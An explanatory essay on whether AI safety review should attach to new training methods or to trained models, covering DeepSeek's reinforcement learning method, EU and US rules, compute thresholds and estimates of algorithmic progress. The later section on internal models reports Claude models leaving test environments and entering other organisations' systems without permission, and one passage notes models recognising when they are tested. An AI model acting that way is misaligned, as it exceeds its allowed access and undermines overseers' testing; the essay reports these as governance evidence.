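# Should safety review attach to new AI training methods or to trained models?

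## What is a training method, and when can it be reviewed?

In a safety review of artificial intelligence (AI), people with some power to demand changes or stop the work examine it for possible harm. They may be regulators, outside assessors or a separate team inside the company. Most current rules call for model review, which examines a trained model, the particular set of learned numbers that a training run produces. Method review would start earlier, with a new training method. A training method is a reusable procedure for producing or improving models, such as an algorithm, a model design or a way of building training data. Reviewers would examine the method before or at its first large-scale use, or before its publication.

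### From raw data to a released model

Today's general-purpose AI models are networks of simple processing units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, divides the process into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task.

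Post-training shapes the base model's skills and behaviour. Developers may give the model worked examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or score its outputs and make high-scoring ones more likely (reinforcement learning). They then build software around the model, such as content filters and web access tools. They deploy the result internally for their own use or externally for customers. If they publish the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight.

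Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Pretraining uses a great deal of it, and some laws set a compute threshold, an amount above which legal duties apply. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains came largely from bigger models and pretraining runs before January 2025, and since then have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

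### An example: reinforcement learning on checkable problems

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described one such post-training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and trained it on questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The 26,000 mathematics questions all had a known final answer. The researchers left out proofs, because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is right. One step of the training goes like this:

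1. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
2. A checker, which is an ordinary program, compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems it runs the code against test cases. (A second, simpler reward covers the format of the response.)
3. The algorithm works out how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average.
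4. It adjusts the weights so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average answers less likely.

The third step uses what researchers call the group-relative formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and A_i, the "advantage", sets the direction and strength of the push. Suppose the model gives four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so each reward lies 0.5 above or below it. The squared deviations are all 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing gives +1, −1, −1, +1. (This divides by the full number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in writing the formula out. Dividing by one fewer, another common convention, would give about ±0.87.)

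With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the single correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers carry extra weight. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and nothing is reinforced, so the method can only build on what the base model already gets right some of the time.

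Two mechanisms keep the training stable. One caps how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an answer, and the other penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and the format, yet the model's responses grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking. A model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers is called a reasoning model.

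### One method, many models

The group-relative formula had first appeared about a year earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a way to save computing. The standard algorithm then, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer will score. The group-relative formula uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second network. The researchers tried it on a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, and the model's score on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

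DeepSeek later trained another developer's base models with much the same recipe as in its big run. A mathematics model with 7 billion weights reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, and a general model with 32 billion reached 47.0%. DeepSeek's own base model, with 671 billion, had reached 77.9%. These three models, with their very different abilities, would be separate cases for a reviewer of models but a single case for a reviewer of methods.

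A single base model can also be trained with different methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes how different post-training turns one Olmo base model into a model for explicit reasoning, a model for conversation, and a model that went straight to reinforcement learning without any worked examples. Outsiders can also use the released materials to continue training. *WildTrace* (2026) used the group-relative method, with groups of 8, on a 7-billion-weight Olmo model solely to study whether one can detect which data a model was trained on.

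A model can also gain a capability without being trained by the method that first produced it. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its reasoning models. That model scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Developers can distill a model this way without doing any reinforcement learning themselves, so a review that covered only the reinforcement learning step would miss them.

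*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, distinguishes several kinds of method: changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques for handling longer inputs, optimisations for particular hardware, and improvements in data. It puts reasoning training in a separate category of changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. This matters because efficiency is the usual measure of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines progress in AI software (often called algorithmic progress) as improvements in algorithms or data that reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match its benefit. A rule that identified important methods by this number alone would be hard to apply to the DeepSeek example.

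### Seven points at which review can attach

| Stage | What a reviewer can see | What a refusal still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | The idea, its purpose, the team's expectations | The experiments |
| Small experiment | Code, and test scores of small models | Scaling up, and spread beyond the team |
| Publication | The written recipe and its results | Wide circulation, but not the team's own use |
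| Plan for a large run | Method, data, computing budget, forecasts | That run, but not other developers' runs |
| Trained model | Behaviour in tests | Use and release |
| Internal use | What the model does in real work | Further use, and release |
| Release | Public use and misuse | Access to a hosted service, but not to downloaded weights |

A developer may publish a training method before it releases a model trained with it, or at the same time. DeepSeek published the formula in February 2024, eleven months before it released its reasoning model, but it explained how to train such a model only when it released the weights. A review triggered by publication would miss methods that companies keep secret.

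Refusing a method at the research plan stage prevents the most, but that is also when the reviewer knows the least about it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports mixed expert opinions on risk assessment before development. Many experts thought it could help as a good practice, but several doubted that anyone can forecast capabilities that early, and some worried about "security theatre".

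Small experiments provide actual data, and researchers have to run them to develop and validate a new method, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. But the results can mislead. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The gains appeared when the team moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. A reviewer who looked only at the first trials would probably have approved the method. Size was not the only factor, since the 7-billion-weight mathematics model did improve. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with training compute and small tests understate it. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind most current models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as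 efficient at 3 × 10^16.

Before a large run, the developer has chosen a method and has smaller models to study, but any dangerous model the run might produce does not exist yet. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers test those smaller models, try to forecast the result of the large run, and delay it if the warning signs are serious enough. They could then change the design, the data or the training tasks. It is hard to decide which runs count as large. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run used 512 chips for about 198 hours and cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, not including the existing base model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator who watches for spending on that scale would miss a run like DeepSeek's.

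Once a trained model exists, reviewers can test it instead of guessing from a description. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made the classic case for review at this stage, arguing that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biochemical weapons, during training and immediately after it. Such tests need access to the model, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that current techniques are not robust to models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Certified Safe* (2024) concludes that regulation has to begin during training at the latest, because thieves can target a model as soon as its training starts.

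Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. They can put it to work on capabilities research, which aims to make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, while the public knows nothing about it. Few outsiders can see this stage. One exception is an embedded evaluator, an assessor who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

Training methods still matter after a model is released, because someone may invent a better post-training method for a model that has already passed its tests. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) therefore recommends that developers keep watching for such improvements after deployment. Developers can respond by adding safeguards or closing access if the model is hosted, but not if its weights are open. DeepSeek acknowledged that others could fine-tune its public model in ways that weaken its safety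 protections.

### Strong and weak forms of method review

In its strong form, method review requires approval before research begins or before its results are published. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists one such option for enforcing limits on AI research, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to the authorities before publishing. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes a similar process for research that builds deceptive behaviour into models. Projects in its high-risk tier would register with an institutional review body, report progress regularly and pass an external review before publication. Lawyers call such a rule a prior restraint if a government imposes it and can forbid publication in advance.

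The weak forms leave researchers free to proceed. In one, a developer notifies a regulator about a new method. In another, using a new method triggers closer review of the resulting models. Some proposals for company policy already take a similar approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they explain how their capability assessments account for improvements in post-training. One framework scored 10% on this because it provided for repeat assessments as technology matures but included no safety margin or forecasting.

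A regulator could also start with weak requirements and make them stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests doing this for large training runs, first requiring notification, then a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually preapproval, which regulators already require for some high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches. A regulator could apply the same steps to training methods, too.

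The two forms of review differ mainly in how much foresight they require. A reviewer who must approve a method has to predict from a description and some small tests what it will do at scale, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that the field has no strong basis for such predictions. A reviewer who only orders extra tests can misjudge the method and still discover the mistake by testing the model. By then, however, the method may be public, and developers whom the reviewer does not oversee may be using it.

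Either form also needs a definition of "new", and the DeepSeek case shows how hard that could be to write. If the formula was the new method, review was due in February 2024, when the evidence was a five-point gain on a small mathematics model. The later success used the same formula, but it depended on three changes: a simple checker replaced the learned scoring model, the model was given no worked examples beforehand, and the base model was almost a hundred times larger. It is therefore hard to say when DeepSeek should have filed for review.

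## What do today's rules examine, and what do they miss?

The main AI safety regimes of late 2026 apply to trained models or to the companies that build them. None of the five in this table requires approval for a new training method.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Notify the European Commission, document and test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will; monitoring after release |
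| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model, report critical incidents | Model report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures | Much the same, plus registration for large developers | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours |
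| Company safety frameworks | Mostly the capabilities that tests find | Test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards | Mostly before release |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, an internal checking team, outside audits, board oversight | During training and deployment |

### How the regimes work

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which fills in the details of the Act. The Code requires monitoring after release, which Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite as one of the few emerging norms for models already in use.

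California's threshold is ten times as high. Under the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has "initiated the training of" a model that will exceed the threshold. But it doesn't have to publish anything about that model until it makes the model available to others. Its report must then cover seven basic items, including the release date, languages and intended uses, none of which concerns how the company trained the model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

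California's SB 53 is meant to let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence for it, and give the state power to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as a way to produce evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's isn't in force yet. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the public will have no right to see the incident reports. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

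The big developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and each company decides who applies its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities by severity, with "critical" at the top. In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking capabilities in one of its models, as Bilge recounts in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had just dismantled the team that makes such assessments.

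President Trump signed the newest of the five, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though it leaves room for later legislation. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

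### Where the rules already touch on methods

The EU Act comes closest to covering training methods directly. Developers must keep technical documentation that describes their "training methodologies and techniques" and the reasons for key design choices, and regulators can request it. Regulators could learn about a new method this way, but they have no power to approve it in advance. A developer could also meet this requirement with a description written after the training run.

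The Code of Practice addresses training methods by comparing new models with earlier ones. A developer can do less work on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed in full. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference, such as a change in architecture, that would foreseeably increase the risk. A new training method could disqualify a model, but only if the developer foresees the danger or it shows up in the benchmark results. The Code also lists further post-training, added tools and more computing during use as changes that may require an updated report.

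Training methods matter in two parts of California's law. The compute count includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by counting pretraining alone. A "substantially modified version" of a model also needs a new report. But the law leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so companies could differ on whether a new round of reinforcement learning counts.

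Some companies have gone further voluntarily. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related techniques. Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them directly, and any rule that uses new methods as a trigger will face the same problem.

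Under the Accord's first layer, companies are asked to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This monitoring starts earlier than a check before release, but by then the company is already training the model, using a method that nobody outside the company has examined.

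### What a compute threshold counts poorly

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, lists three reasons the link between compute and capability has weakened: some operations add more capability than others, developers use compute that the usual count leaves out, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

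The usual count of training compute adds pretraining and post-training together and weights every operation equally. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. DeepSeek's case looks similar. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, so including it would raise the total by only about 20%, despite the model's large gains on the AIME. Thresholds set a factor of ten apart are too coarse to detect such a small increase.

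Regulators could account for better pretraining algorithms by lowering the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI argues that this won't be enough, because the stages of training are also changing, and nobody understands well how much capability each stage adds or how the stages interact.

Distillation is harder still to count, because most policies include only the training of the "student" model, not that of its "teacher". In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. That was a much simpler kind of language model, so the ratio may not carry over. If it did, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would fall under the California law, while its student, at 6 × 10^24, would be below even the EU threshold.

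Synthetic data, which other models generate for training, raises the same question of whose computing counts. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU includes this computing in its total. A Biden administration executive order, no longer in force, did not, and SB 53 doesn't mention it. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, can also take a lot of computing to train and run, but the usual count leaves them out.

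### What changes after training

Developers and users can also spend more computing each time they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. Researchers call this inference scaling. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing it with pretraining, in which every quantity is in factors of ten:

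effective scale = pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computing per task should perform about like a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, because the exponent rises from 24 to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. (Ord rounds this up to 10^27.) A model well under both thresholds would therefore perform like one above both. The 0.7 is uncertain. Studies put it between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range of 10^26 to 10^28 in this example, and even the lowest value reaches California's threshold.

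Inference scaling helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and many techniques reach a point where more computing adds nothing. Getting past that point takes research, and by early 2025 OpenAI had a model that could use 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning, which would in effect be a rule about a training method. Ord worries that the second threshold would make the law more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

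Tools can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Developers build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model search files, run code, keep notes or divide a job among several copies of itself. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Scaffolding costs little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy a design once it is public.

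Continual learning would also weaken the rules, because a model that kept learning from its users would change its weights after release, and tests done before release would soon be out of date. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) gives the example of a model that passes its audit but slowly gains dangerous biological skills through a pharmaceutical company's everyday use. There could eventually be at least as many models as users. When Wilf-Townsend wrote this in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learned this way, although the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day.

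This gap is the strongest reason to review methods, because regulators can't test millions of diverging copies but could examine the one procedure by which they all learn. Wilf-Townsend similarly mentions that regulators might move "upstream" and control how developers allow their models to change. The alternative, continuously monitoring individual copies, would raise serious privacy concerns.

### Models that stay inside the company

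A release date is a poor deadline for reviewing a model that its developer uses internally for months beforehand or never releases. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to review their safeguards before they decide to use a frontier model "extensively internally". They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require them to describe training methods.

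Three months is long enough for a capable model to contribute a lot to designing its successor. The state might then learn about the first model only after the company had used it to develop new training methods. Ziosi lists this kind of feedback, in which AI takes over AI research, among the problems California still has to address.

Testing a model before release doesn't protect against harm that the testing itself causes. Mascellino reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. A review before training might have caught a dangerous method, but it would not have fixed a badly isolated test environment.

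### The argument from "non-model gains"

Goemans and colleagues pull many of these gaps together into one argument. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which is subject to the rules in question. They define non-model gains as capability improvements that don't come from "pre-training or standard post-training techniques", and they sort the present ones into three groups:

- Inference gain comes from more computing during use.
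- Systems gain comes from scaffolding, tools or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from restricted resources, such as a government's classified data on software flaws.

Robot bodies, continual learning and the combined effects of many interacting AI systems may become important later. Tests before release will therefore miss more and more, since a developer can't try everything outsiders will do with a model.

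The evidence for inference gain includes a small Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, that used a new inference technique to match the larger reasoning model o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. These results show that weaker models can match or beat stronger ones on particular tests, but not how close a weaker model can come on a task such as designing a weapon. The authors want better measurements.

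One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems were built on models at or near the frontier, so on this view the model remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but they reply that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheaper models improve, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. This seems right, and it doesn't imply that model review no longer works. They propose adding to model review rather than replacing it.

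The argument's implications for training methods are less clear. The category isn't as separate from training as its name suggests, because long reasoning did little for models until reinforcement learning taught them to use it. Someone who reviewed that training method in 2024 could have predicted part of the inference gain. But scaffolds and classified databases aren't training methods, so a review of training methods would miss them, just as a review of models does.

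One remedy in the paper resembles the weak form of method review. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor research papers, code repositories and benchmark leaderboards for new techniques, and retest their released models when one appears.

### The case for testing models

Defenders of model review can answer that a test measures what a model does, however the model was trained. If a new kind of reinforcement learning makes a model better at hacking, a good hacking test should show it, even if the tester has never heard of the method. A reviewer of methods would have to predict that improvement. The same test also works on a distilled copy of the model.

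Microsoft and OpenAI both want the law to build on tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls reliable testing "the foundation for understanding AI" and proposes mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Both companies would be subject to such rules and keep valuable training methods secret, so they have their own reasons to prefer tests of finished models.

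Epoch AI criticises compute thresholds but suggests using them to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, without expecting them to predict exactly what a model can do. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable across companies. The most capable models will probably keep coming from the companies that spend the most. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024 partly because it applied strict standards based on size alone. SB 53 uses size mainly to decide who must disclose.

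This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are imprecise, because later tests will clear any harmless models the filter lets in. It's a weaker answer for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the law may not require any tests of it. Models below the threshold are no longer a marginal case. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California's method of counting operations gives the same result, SB 53's duties don't apply to those models, although the lower EU threshold may still catch them.

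SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it. A threshold based on the number of training operations does fairly well on all three. "A significant new training method" would be hard to define in advance and harder for an outsider to verify, so anyone who wants the state to add such a trigger will need good evidence of how much new methods contribute.

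## How much do new methods add to what a model can do?

Better methods and data probably account for about half of recent progress in AI models, and possibly much more. How fast they improve is less certain. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 to 60 a year, partly because the evidence is poor and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for different quantities.

### Expressing a method's benefit as computing

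The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with a new method at 10^24 FLOP does as well as one trained the old way at 3 × 10^24, the method has a gain of 3. Training many such pairs at full size would cost too much, so researchers often work from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The standard one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a test text.
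- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and B set how much extra loss comes from a limited model and from limited data.
- α and β set how quickly those two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Suppose, in round numbers, that α and β are both 0.3. With ten times the compute, a developer can make N and D each about 3.16 times larger. The last two terms then shrink by a factor of 3.16^0.3, or about 1.41, so the avoidable loss (everything above E) falls by 29%. A new method that cuts the avoidable loss by 29% with no extra compute therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that cuts it by 10% has a gain of about 2. Because a small change in loss corresponds to a large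 change in compute, small errors in measuring loss produce large errors in the estimated gain.

Researchers can calculate the gain from some methods fairly directly. In 2022 researchers worked out a better balance between model size and amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that this change alone cut the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the frontier model sizes of the time.

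### Three estimates of the yearly rate

To estimate a yearly rate, Ho and colleagues added time to the scaling law. They replaced N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, which grow exponentially over time even if the real quantities stay the same. They fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on old, widely used collections of text. The computing needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year that is usually rounded to 3. Their confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction per year.

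This figure describes a past period and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reasoning models. During that period, growth in computing power contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

A later team with the same first author, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what finished models can do. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then related capability to training compute:

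capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same recipe to train models of several sizes within each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

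The weak point is k, the rate at which methods improve. The estimate is a factor of 5 a year from the oldest Llama generation, 4 from the second and 20 from the third, with a full uncertainty range of 1 to 50. The team is suspicious of the third figure but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

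In the same study, frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale. With computing held fixed, better methods and data would have added about 0.3 points a year, or a little over half of that gain. The range for this estimate is also wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level on a public capability index, it identifies the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute, and fits a line through the records from 2023 to 2025. In the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that weights the levels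 by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What it compares | Rate per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 | About 2 to 5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability of finished frontier models | About 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |

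A LessWrong reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing power. When a model like that is the first to reach some level of capability, the next model to reach it looks like a great leap in efficiency. The reader expects that without these two models the rate would be close to earlier estimates.

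This is a good reason not to use 60 as the speed at which the best methods improve. It matters less to a regulator who wants to know how soon a second company could match a dangerous model, because the second company saves whatever the first one wasted. Distillation could also inflate a catch-up rate, because the teacher model's computing isn't counted, so Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data.

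### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The two later estimates depend on outsiders' figures for how much computing the leading companies use. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released some information of its own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan was replying to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss.

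Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has recently been so fast that it has dominated the growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, many of them far fewer, and some of these models advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research.

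*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread, cites an Anthropic co-founder's clarification that the figure of 10^26 includes post-training. The low totals therefore don't come from leaving out reinforcement learning. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of this is not counted in any one model's total. A company can therefore spend more on computing every year while its final training runs stay the same size.

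Anthropic also says that outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute, which affects the estimates above. If those guesses have become more inflated over time, some of the apparent growth in compute was actually improvement in methods, and Anthropic's methods have improved faster than the public data suggest.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

Kaplan also compares models with nearly the same pretraining loss but different later training. The next table shows the figures as 凤凰网 reports them. The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds using the method of Ho and colleagues. The last column shows Ho and colleagues' earlier scores, which come from public data.

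| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Score from public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models aren't comparable, because each company uses its own test text. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives matching index figures for the Claude models, GPT-4.5 and o3. Within each company, models rank in the same order on the public scores, so the pattern doesn't depend on how Anthropic ran its tests.

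GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 0.51 points higher on the public scale. That equals about 11 months of progress at the frontier's average speed of 0.55 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.41 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about nine months of progress. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o1 and o3 but scored below both.

The formula of Ho and colleagues converts the gap between GPT-4o and o1 into a compute-equivalent gain. With their average k, the gain is exp(0.51 / 0.168), or about 21, and with their highest and lowest k it is about 13 and 70. This figure is very rough because it rests on the assumption that more pretraining would eventually have given GPT-4o the same skills, and because it includes gains that came from letting o1 think for longer rather than from the training method. But since the extra training probably took less than a tenth of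 GPT-4o's pretraining compute, most of the difference must have come from something other than the amount of training.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the gains came from post-training and from using more computing for reinforcement learning. So o1 owes its lead over GPT-4o largely to a new method, but it is less clear how much a new method contributed to o3's lead over o1. Much of that lead may come from more training with the same method.

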